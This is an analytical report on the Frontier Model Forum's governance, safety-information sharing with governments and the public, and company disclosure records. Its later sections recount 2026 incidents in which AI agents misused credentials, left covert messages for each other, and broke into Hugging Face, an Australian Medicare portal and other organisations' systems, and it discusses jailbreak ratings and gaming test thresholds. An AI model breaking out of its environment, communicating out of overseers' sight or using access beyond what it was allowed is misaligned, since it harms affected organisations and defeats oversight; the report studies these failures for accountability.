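The form defines a conflict of interest more narrowly than the medical definition does. For the IRS, a conflict arises when someone with authority over an organisation could benefit financially from their own decision, including through a business they are closely associated with. Competing duties to two organisations don't count unless the person has a material financial interest. A Forum director who owns shares in her employer might therefore have a conflict, but loyalty to the employer alone might not count as one. The Forum's own policy may be broader, but the summary of it in the filing mentions only financial interests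 and family.

Even a broad conflict-of-interest policy would be hard to apply to decisions that affect every member. The usual remedy is for the person with the conflict to stay out of the decision, which works if, say, a director's husband runs a firm that is bidding for a contract with the Forum. But if the board had to decide whether to publish a weakness that all the members' models shared, every company director would have to stay out, which in the first year would have left Meserole to decide alone.

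The Forum told the IRS that, as of June 2024, it had no whistleblower policy and no policy on keeping and destroying documents. It had hired its first staff within the previous year. It also said that it had spent that year developing its basic governing documents and planned to do more, so it may well have adopted both policies since.

A whistleblower policy encourages staff to report illegal acts or breaches of the organisation's own rules, promises to protect them from retaliation, and explains whom to report to. Staff have some legal protection even without one. The IRS notes that tax-exempt organisations, too, face criminal liability if they retaliate against someone who reports a federal offence.

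But an ordinary policy might not help in the most important case, where a Forum employee learns that a member is withholding an alarming test result. The company may have broken no law or Forum rule, so the employee might have nothing to report under the policy. If all the directors come from the members, the employee also has no director to turn to who is independent of the members. A policy designed for this case would have to cover withheld safety information explicitly and name somebody outside the companies who could receive the complaint.

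The Forum's lack of a document policy matters less, though records could settle a later dispute about what a company told the Forum and when. The Forum did report keeping minutes of its board and committee meetings.

### The executive director and the Forum's publications

Meserole came from outside the member companies. He previously ran the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He may therefore be more willing to disagree with the companies than someone on secondment from one of them. But he answers to the board, which in an organisation like this would normally hire and dismiss the director. According to the filing, unnamed "independent persons" helped to set his salary. If the Forum used "independent" as the form defines it, they could have been the company directors.

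Neither the filing nor the annual report explains who approves a publication. The Forum reported in the filing that no governance decisions needed approval from members or anyone else outside the board. But that answer concerns matters such as removing directors or dissolving the organisation, and the companies can already exert control through the directors they appoint.

The Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of its papers suggest that members have a good deal of say in some of them. In its annual report, the Forum describes a March 2025 brief on how much to disclose about biological safety tests as preliminary thinking across its member firms. It says a May 2025 brief highlights "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for extra safeguards.

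It is hard to present a paper as the members' shared view if one of them rejects it, so a single reluctant company could get a passage softened without a formal veto. This does little harm in a paper on good practice, which is more useful if all the companies accept it. It would do much more harm in a warning about a particular model, because the model's developer would have the most reason to hold out.

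### The advisory board that the founders promised

The Forum's founders planned to give outsiders a role. In its launch announcement of July 2023, the Forum said it would set up an advisory board in the coming months, with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, to help guide its strategy and priorities. In October 2023, the board was still due "in the coming months", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023). In 2024, the Forum still wrote on its website that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, "will" inform its work. Neither the annual report of December 2025 nor the same web page, as of September 2026, mentions the board.

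There is no obvious public record of who sat on this board or of any meeting. The founders may have dropped the idea, or the board may have met privately for a while. Either way, outsiders cannot readily look up who speaks for civil society inside the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met every two months and helped to inform three of its briefs. This probably improves the briefs. But experts in a working group usually discuss the subject on the agenda, while a standing adviser can ask why a subject isn't on it. An adviser can also alert others to a problem by resigning publicly. Neither working-group experts nor advisers have a vote, and the founders never offered outsiders one.

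The Forum's founders could have followed the Partnership on AI or MLCommons, which both have members from outside the industry, but the Forum admits only companies. A mixed membership gives outsiders a right to take part, though it doesn't guarantee independence, since the companies might still provide most of the money or hold most of the votes. Companies may also be less willing to accept outsiders in a body that handles their secrets.

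### Who controls the AI Safety Fund

The Forum also helps decide which outside researchers get money to study its members' models. The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and has had more than $10 million to give away. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The fund awarded 11 grants worth over $5.2 million that November, after an earlier round of 12 grants worth $4 million.

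In its first round, the AI Safety Fund gave grants to researchers it had approached, and only for work on models companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule excluded unreleased models, about which outsiders know least. For the second round, the Forum chose projects from a wider field of over 100 proposals, through what its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls "a rigorous review process". How independent that process was depends on who the reviewers were and whether company staff could reject a project that might embarrass their employer. Researchers who hope for another grant may also be careful about what they publish, even if nobody asks them to be.

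The annual report describes the work of two grantees. SecureBio built a 322-question test of how well models can help with practical problems in virology, and has made it available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help someone use bacteria as a weapon. The prompts and related papers are waiting for an information-hazard review, which checks whether publishing them would help people do harm.

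Publishing material like this without a review would be reckless, but the annual report doesn't identify the reviewers. A reviewer from a member company could hold up a paper because it was dangerous or because it made the company's model look bad, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The Forum could avoid this problem by letting reviewers who don't work for its members decide what to publish, and by setting them a deadline.

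In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's stated aims included advancing "independent research". Its current mandates omit the word "independent". Organisations reword their mission statements for many reasons, so the change is only weak evidence about the Forum's independence.

### The case for member control

There is a serious argument for letting the companies run the Forum. They employ many of the people who know how frontier models fail, and they hold the data. A company might refuse to describe an unpatched jailbreak to a body whose board included its critics or a government official who could use the information against it. An independent body without access to this information would have little to pass on. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share such information with each other, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum has since set up an information-sharing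 function.

The Forum also openly acknowledges that its members fund and oversee it. It doesn't claim to be a regulator, and we shouldn't judge it as one.

But the argument about expertise and secrets applies mainly to the people who handle the information. It supports having the companies' engineers in the working groups and limiting who can see the details of an attack. It is a much weaker reason for company representatives, most of them policy staff, to hold every board seat. A director from outside the industry could vote on whether the Forum should warn a government about a type of weakness without seeing the prompt that triggers it.

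Some companies might share less if outsiders had votes, and nobody can say how much less until a body like this tries it. The Forum could start with a smaller step by letting its staff send an urgent warning to a government without the board's approval. Members would know this before they shared anything, so some might share less, but no company could stop a warning once the staff had the information.

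## What safety information reaches governments and civil society

The Forum's staff would also need a channel for urgently warning a government, and in May 2026 the Forum was still only exploring one. The channels it has built so far connect its member companies to each other. Governments learn about frontier models mainly through direct dealings with the companies, often under confidentiality terms. Civil society gets what the companies, governments and the Forum decide to publish.

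### What the companies tell each other

All the member companies signed the sharing agreement of March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope and the legal protections they needed. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and the Forum limited it to serious risks to national security and public safety.

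The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which a company may use information it receives this way, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and planning for incidents. The company may even use the information in training, for instance to generate synthetic examples that fix a known safety gap. Every use has to serve safety or security, so a company shouldn't study a rival's weaknesses to win over the rival's customers. This rule is probably hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read about a competitor's model.

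The nine purposes do not include telling a government or warning the public. The closest is safety research, which includes enabling independent evaluations. Suppose Google's engineers learned through the Forum that another member's unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The published list does not make clear whether Google could tell a regulator. The full agreement may have separate terms for this, and a law that compels reports might override it. Otherwise, every member could learn of a danger through the agreement and be unable to warn the government or the public.

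The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. By February 2026 members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but didn't describe any.

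All of this may be true, but outsiders can't check it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. The Forum's later updates add little, omitting the number of items members shared, the dates, and how many of the six companies contributed. If one member had found a jailbreak in January that worked on everyone's models, the February update could have read the same whether the company told the others the next day or never.

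The most specific examples in these updates come from before the agreement, when the Forum was trying out briefings. It helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports. This was useful, but the companies had already decided to make the information public.

### Sharing that also protects profits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a republished Bloomberg story from April 2026. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

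The copying works by distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. This is often much cheaper than building a model from scratch. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but they object when a competitor does it in breach of their terms of service. According to one unnamed person, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. There is also a safety argument for stopping it. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, such as limits on helping someone create a deadly pathogen, and most Chinese developers let anyone download their models.

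The companies therefore had two good reasons to share, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. The episode is decent evidence that rivals will cooperate through the Forum when doing so protects their revenue, but it provides very little evidence of how they would handle a finding that put their revenue at risk.

Information about the copying also reached people outside the Forum's membership. OpenAI sent Congress a memo about it in February 2026. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and marked it as free to share. They accused six named companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies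 presumably got some of this information from the American developers, though it isn't clear that any of it came through the Forum.

The public now has names, dates and rough quantities for an attack on American AI companies. The Forum's updates contain nothing comparable about weaknesses in those companies' own models. The companies' bias is also reversed here, because they want the government to act more strictly, though against others. Under the cheap-talk model, their alarming claims about copying deserve the same caution as their reassuring claims about their own products.

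### What companies tell the US government

The US government can learn about a model by testing it, which generally provides much better evidence than an industry body's summary. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. CAISI tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

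These agreements bypass the Forum. The five developers include xAI, which isn't a Forum member, but not Amazon or Meta, which are. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that Natasha Crampton, who sits on the Forum's board for Microsoft, welcomed her company's agreement and said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to Microsoft's own testing. The companies also brief officials directly. Anthropic had told senior members of the government about the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model then available only to selected organisations.

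However, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI doesn't have the staff or computing power of the big companies, so even with full access it may miss things that the developer's testers would find. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it. A company could also withdraw from its agreement without breaking any testing law.

Politics can also affect CAISI's judgement. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the post. It is reasonable to be careful about appointing someone who recently worked for a company the office tests. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic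 over military uses of its models, so a future director might conclude that it's risky to appear friendly to a company the White House dislikes, and that fear could bias a report as much as friendliness would.

### The confidential review

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created another, more secretive route in June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. By the same deadline, agencies had to design the voluntary review described earlier, with its 30 days of early access. Through this review, companies can also ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold,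 and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish any. The threshold for review depends only on hacking ability. If a company discovered that its model could help design a pathogen, that alone wouldn't trigger the review, and the government would have to learn of it through CAISI or from the company.

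The White House says it finished its AI framework by the August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most developers of open-source models didn't get a preview, and that a coalition from the left and right called for publication. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so large developers could prepare for rules that their smaller rivals hadn't seen.

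How voluntary the review is remains disputed. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises mandatory licensing. But the government had used export controls in June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and suggests that developers cooperate with the government because resisting would be worse for them.

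This pressure probably gets the government access to more models than a request alone would. It also widens the gap between what the government and the company want, which, according to the cheap-talk model, should make the company's own statements vaguer. A company has reason to speak guardedly about a model the government could take off the market. The NSA's tests reduce this problem for the abilities they cover, but the agency still has to take the company's word for everything else.

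### When Britain lost early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. That arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when AISI published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Later that month, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until a US review was complete. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

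The US then reversed its position, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

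Narayan was cautious about how long the new arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The main obstacle in this case was a government, so a more independent industry body might not have helped. The Forum's six members are all American companies, and the White House could presumably make the same request of a sharing scheme they run. The dispute also makes silence harder to interpret, because an outsider who noticed the missing test couldn't have known whether Anthropic was hiding a bad result or following instructions from Washington. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing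 Trump Policy* says Anthropic didn't tell AISI why it withheld the Mythos update.

### What civil society receives

The Frontier Model Forum's mandate includes civil society, but its web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three updates: the March 2025 announcement, the February 2026 progress update and the May 2026 brief. All three are about how the sharing works, and none contains a warning about a particular model or describes an incident.

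In February, the Forum said it aimed to extend its sharing to other AI companies, build channels to governments and other stakeholders as needed, and distribute tools too sensitive to publish. Some civil society researchers might eventually get those tools, but other AI companies come first in the plan, and the Forum set no date for anyone else.

Outsiders do get some useful material from the Forum. It publishes briefs on good practice, and in November 2026 it released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares to the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each one from zero to three on four questions:

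- How much does it let an attacker do that other available tools don't?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, with the first question counting most. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the scale before then. Outside researchers can criticise the draft and later use the same terms as the companies, but they still don't know how many jailbreaks the Forum's members have found, or what ratings those would get.

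Civil society also learns from companies' own reports, from government testers when they publish, and from journalists. Companies have often disclosed incidents late, as they did with the break-outs of 2026. The US government's arrangements won't necessarily make up for this, because findings that companies share under nondisclosure terms may not be passed on. In December, the White House published some milestones for the six companies that have signed its voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and that their board committees would aim to review compliance by the end of January 2027. The milestones CNA lists don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

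### What the reasons for secrecy justify

Companies and governments have several good reasons to keep safety information confidential, but none of them justifies as much secrecy as it is used to defend.

The most important reason to withhold information is that some details would help people do harm. Even a general description can sometimes help an attacker find a vulnerability. None of this applies to the number of jailbreaks that members shared last year, or to how long the companies took to fix them. If a current figure might reveal that a serious vulnerability is still unfixed, the Forum could publish the figure six months later.

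Companies also have trade secrets. A vulnerability report may reveal how a company trained its model or built its safeguards, which competitors could use. That is a good reason to remove technical details before sharing the report beyond the company's engineers and their counterparts at the Forum. But the number of problems a member reported, if any, isn't a trade secret and shouldn't be hidden as one, even though the company might find it embarrassing.

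Antitrust law is a more complicated reason, because it does restrict what competitors may tell each other. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if the fear has little basis. US officials have doubted that companies need an exemption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the combination to keep rivals out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him and cites a 2014 statement in which US antitrust enforcers said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns.

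The enforcers' statement distinguished such information from facts about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Companies can share most jailbreaks and signs of an intrusion without raising antitrust concerns. Capabilities of concern are harder to classify, since a warning about an unreleased model may also reveal to rivals what the company is about to launch. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle questions about capabilities or release dates. This could be one reason the Forum's examples are mostly about weaknesses and defences. But antitrust law is about dealings between competitors, so it gives a company little reason to keep a danger from a government or last year's totals from the public.

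Companies may also fear that a frank memo to CAISI will reach a newspaper or a competitor, because anyone can request documents from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The act has exemptions for trade secrets, confidential commercial information and classified material, but a company can't be certain in advance how an agency or a court will apply them. It would be sensible to give companies clearer protection for what they submit. However, the act doesn't cover the Forum, which is a private non-profit and could publish statistics about its own sharing without giving the government any documents.

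The government's main reason for keeping the US review secret is national security. Semafor's commentator, Reed, accepts that secret safety tests don't inspire confidence, but argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private. He also thinks there is not yet much of a test to hide, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. De Mooy accepts the case for reviewing models before release and for keeping the test methods classified. She compares the review to export controls, for which the US has for decades published the threshold, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

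De Mooy's comparison is persuasive about deadlines and about who takes part in the review, since publishing those wouldn't help an attacker much. It is weaker for the threshold itself, because the length of an encryption key is a plain number, whereas a model's measured hacking ability depends on the test. A company that knew the threshold might also train its model to score just below it. De Mooy suggests a simpler public screen, based on computing power or broad capabilities, which would avoid some of these problems. Developers would know that a review was coming without learning how the NSA runs it.

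The Forum's worry about penalties is also relevant to secrecy. In its May brief, the Forum warns against schemes in which joining a discussion triggers a legal duty to report. That is a fair argument for keeping an individual company's early findings from a regulator's enforcement staff, at least for a while. But it is in tension with a mandate to inform governments, and it doesn't apply to figures that combine data from all members.

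Combined figures also have problems. With only six members, an outsider might guess which company was behind a single critical jailbreak, and a company could inflate the total by submitting trivial ones. The new rating scale would help with trivial submissions, but its scores depend on what other tools can already do, so the number of critical jailbreaks could fall because attackers' other tools had improved, even if no model had become safer. The Forum could also publish the typical time between a member finding a problem and telling the others, and between telling them and fixing it, which would be harder to misread. Publishing figures like these is possible, since CAISI has already disclosed its number of evaluations, and the three agencies named companies and gave dates in their warning about copying.

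## How companies have kept their promises to disclose

An industry body can pass on only what its members tell it, so even good statistics from the Forum would mean little if the companies withheld their worst findings. Companies have been promising to share safety information since 2023. Researchers have graded the companies' published evidence and written promises, and in 2026 several companies had embarrassing incidents to report.

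### The promises made to the White House in 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including the Forum's four founders, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, security, watermarking and research on risks to society, among other things. One is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, trust and safety risks, and attempts to get around safeguards. Another is to publish reports on the models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

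Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

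The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Has joined a forum for developing shared safety standards and practices | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
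| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 |

The two companies that met the last indicator, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to let the US government's testers (now CAISI) examine their models. Google and Microsoft have since made similar agreements, so four companies would now meet the same standard.

These indicators mostly measure whether an arrangement exists. All 16 companies met the first one because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency. Amazon and Anthropic got credit for sharing with other companies because they belonged to the Forum, "which facilitates information-sharing among companies". The evidence stops in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement. The Forum's known examples from before then involve material that companies were publishing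 anyway, and Wang and colleagues meant to count only information that went beyond public disclosure. The Forum may have passed on other information in that period, but the scores are not independent evidence that it did.

The credit for membership explains little of the members' overall lead. Without the two indicators that gave this credit, the gap between members and other companies shrinks only from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The Forum's members published more than the other companies on most subjects.

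All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards companies for disclosing capabilities. This pattern roughly fits the model of withholding described earlier, although a company such as Adobe, which makes image tools, may have had few dangerous abilities to test for.

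A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof of what they had done, and some may not be free to reveal what they told a government. A company could have briefed officials in private every month and still scored zero. But asking the companies directly didn't help much. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review whose author contacted the first seven signatories and heard back from six. She also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical measures such as red-teaming.

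Companies can also judge their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited this as public reporting instead, because a separate commitment to share information would be redundant if publication satisfied it. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

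### What the companies' own safety policies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve that existed. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised a framework but hadn't published one.

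The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion could range from 0%, meaning that the framework didn't mention the matter, to 100%. One researcher scored three of the four parts of each framework, another scored the governance part, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is worse than its peers.

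One of the 65 criteria is whether the framework sets out what information the company will share, and with which companies or government bodies. The median score on this criterion was 25%. It makes up only about 0.4% of the overall score, so readers can learn almost nothing about it from a company's overall result.

Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 90%. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones at the time. It also promised to share information about worrying abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. G42 promised to share threat intelligence with other companies and more detailed information with the government of the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI had helped to write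 G42's framework, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but was vague about the recipients. OpenAI mentioned working with governments and industry bodies but didn't specify what it would tell them.

The two sets of scores look very different for the Forum's six members:

| Company | Information-sharing indicators met by the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Written promise to share with peers and governments (Stelling and colleagues) |
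|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Anthropic | 4 of 4 | 90% |
| Google | 3 of 4 | 50% |
| Meta | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3 of 4 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 4 of 4 | 10% |

OpenAI gets full marks in one column and close to none in the other. Both scores can be right because OpenAI had joined the Forum and opened its models to government testers, but its framework didn't commit it to sharing any particular information with anyone. It could therefore stop sharing at any time without breaking a promise in that document.

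Some of the difference may also come from how Stelling and colleagues divided their criteria. They gave Microsoft 10% for its promise to share with peers and governments, but gave it credit under a separate criterion on evaluation results, partly because it seemed to be sharing substantial detail with the Forum. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently, and they publish their reasoning for all 780 scores so readers can disagree.

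A more serious limitation is that they graded wording, and a company may not keep a well-worded promise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Companies can also change their promises. In an early version of its framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in a version from August 2025 it said only that it "may" do so. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its 90% applies to a document no longer in force.

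All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion because none of them promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A company might still allow this in practice, and the absence of a promise is not evidence that anyone has suppressed a report. But an evaluator who disagrees with a company about a bad result has no published commitment to cite.

### The incidents of 2026

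Neither study could show what a company does when it has bad news that nobody else knows. The 2026 incidents below come closer to showing this. In each, the company responsible was a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected or a government | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
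| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Meta |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press |

In three of the five cases, the public first heard about the incident from someone other than the company whose model was responsible. This doesn't show how often companies disclose incidents, because the table can only include those that became public. It leaves out any that a company hid successfully or failed to notice.

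The time between an incident and its disclosure can also be misleading. A company may take months to notice what its agents did, know but take too long to tell anyone, or decide to keep the matter quiet. Slow detection is a problem of competence and monitoring, and even an honest company can have it. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases without knowing when the company found out, which is the date they are least able to check.

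### Hugging Face and the missing ten days

The Hugging Face case has the most detailed record. On 16 July (15 July in some reports), Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. It didn't name the agent's developer. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models had caused the incident, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

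*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relayed a report's claim that OpenAI had taken that long to tell Hugging Face whose models were behind the attack on it. The ten days run from the weekend of the attack, not from the day OpenAI found out, though the wording suggests that OpenAI knew the whole time and said nothing.

OpenAI gave its own dates in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, set them out in order:

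- On 4 July, activity by OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal system for storing software packages. OpenAI revoked the credentials the agents had misused, deleted messages they had left for each other, fixed the flaw they had exploited, and reported it to the software's vendor.
- On 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack's effects, apparently without suspecting its own models.
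- On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had attacked the internal system again, and began to investigate how far they had got.
- On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own model.

By this account, OpenAI told the public about a day after it learned the truth, and nearly all of the ten days passed before it noticed what had happened. The account comes from OpenAI, which has the most to gain from it, but it is more credible than an ordinary press statement, partly because Hugging Face took part in the exchanges of 16 and 20 July and could contradict a false version of either. OpenAI is also less likely to have invented a story in which it found out almost by accident, since that is embarrassing.

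An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also informed law enforcement and other government bodies, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said OpenAI had been in touch with US officials since discovering the breach.

OpenAI's response to the events of 4 July is harder to excuse. The attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened yet, so there was no victim to notify, but OpenAI had seen its agents take over an internal system and leave messages for each other. It told the vendor about the flaw, which was the right thing to do for other users of that software, but the timeline includes no warning to anyone about the agents. Four days later, the agents found another way to communicate, and by the following weekend they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

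OpenAI's engineers may have seen the July outage as a technical fault that they had repaired. If so, they showed poor judgement rather than a lack of candour. The Forum would leave near misses of this kind to voluntary sharing, which in this case depended on the company recognising that it had something worth sharing.

OpenAI's first public account was also incomplete. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a longer analysis, counting about 17,600 actions by the models over four and a half days. A senior executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the escaped model had also used a Modal customer's account. According to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of the American outlet's reporting, OpenAI hadn't directly addressed that claim but had acknowledged a small number of cases in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The News International's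 *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) reports that by 30 July, OpenAI had put the figure at four accounts on four services.

An incomplete first report isn't necessarily misleading. OpenAI said in its first statement that it was still investigating and would share more later. If outsiders treat every correction as proof of a cover-up, companies will learn to wait until they are certain, and the people affected will find out later. If OpenAI already knew about the other accounts on 21 July and left them out, that would be concealment, but the published dates don't show whether it knew.

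### Delay in the other cases

The Medicare case looks worse for OpenAI. By the dates in the table, the company took 44 to 74 days to find out what its agent had done, then another 10 to 40 days to notify the government whose system was involved. Detection took longer than notification, whichever day in August OpenAI found out.

Even ten days is a long time to leave a government unaware that someone else's software has been inside its website. OpenAI would have needed some time to confirm what the agent did and whether it reached anything sensitive, which is a good reason to send a short notice first and the details later, roughly as it did for Hugging Face. The last 13 days before the public announcement are different because the Australian government also knew by then and could have spoken sooner.

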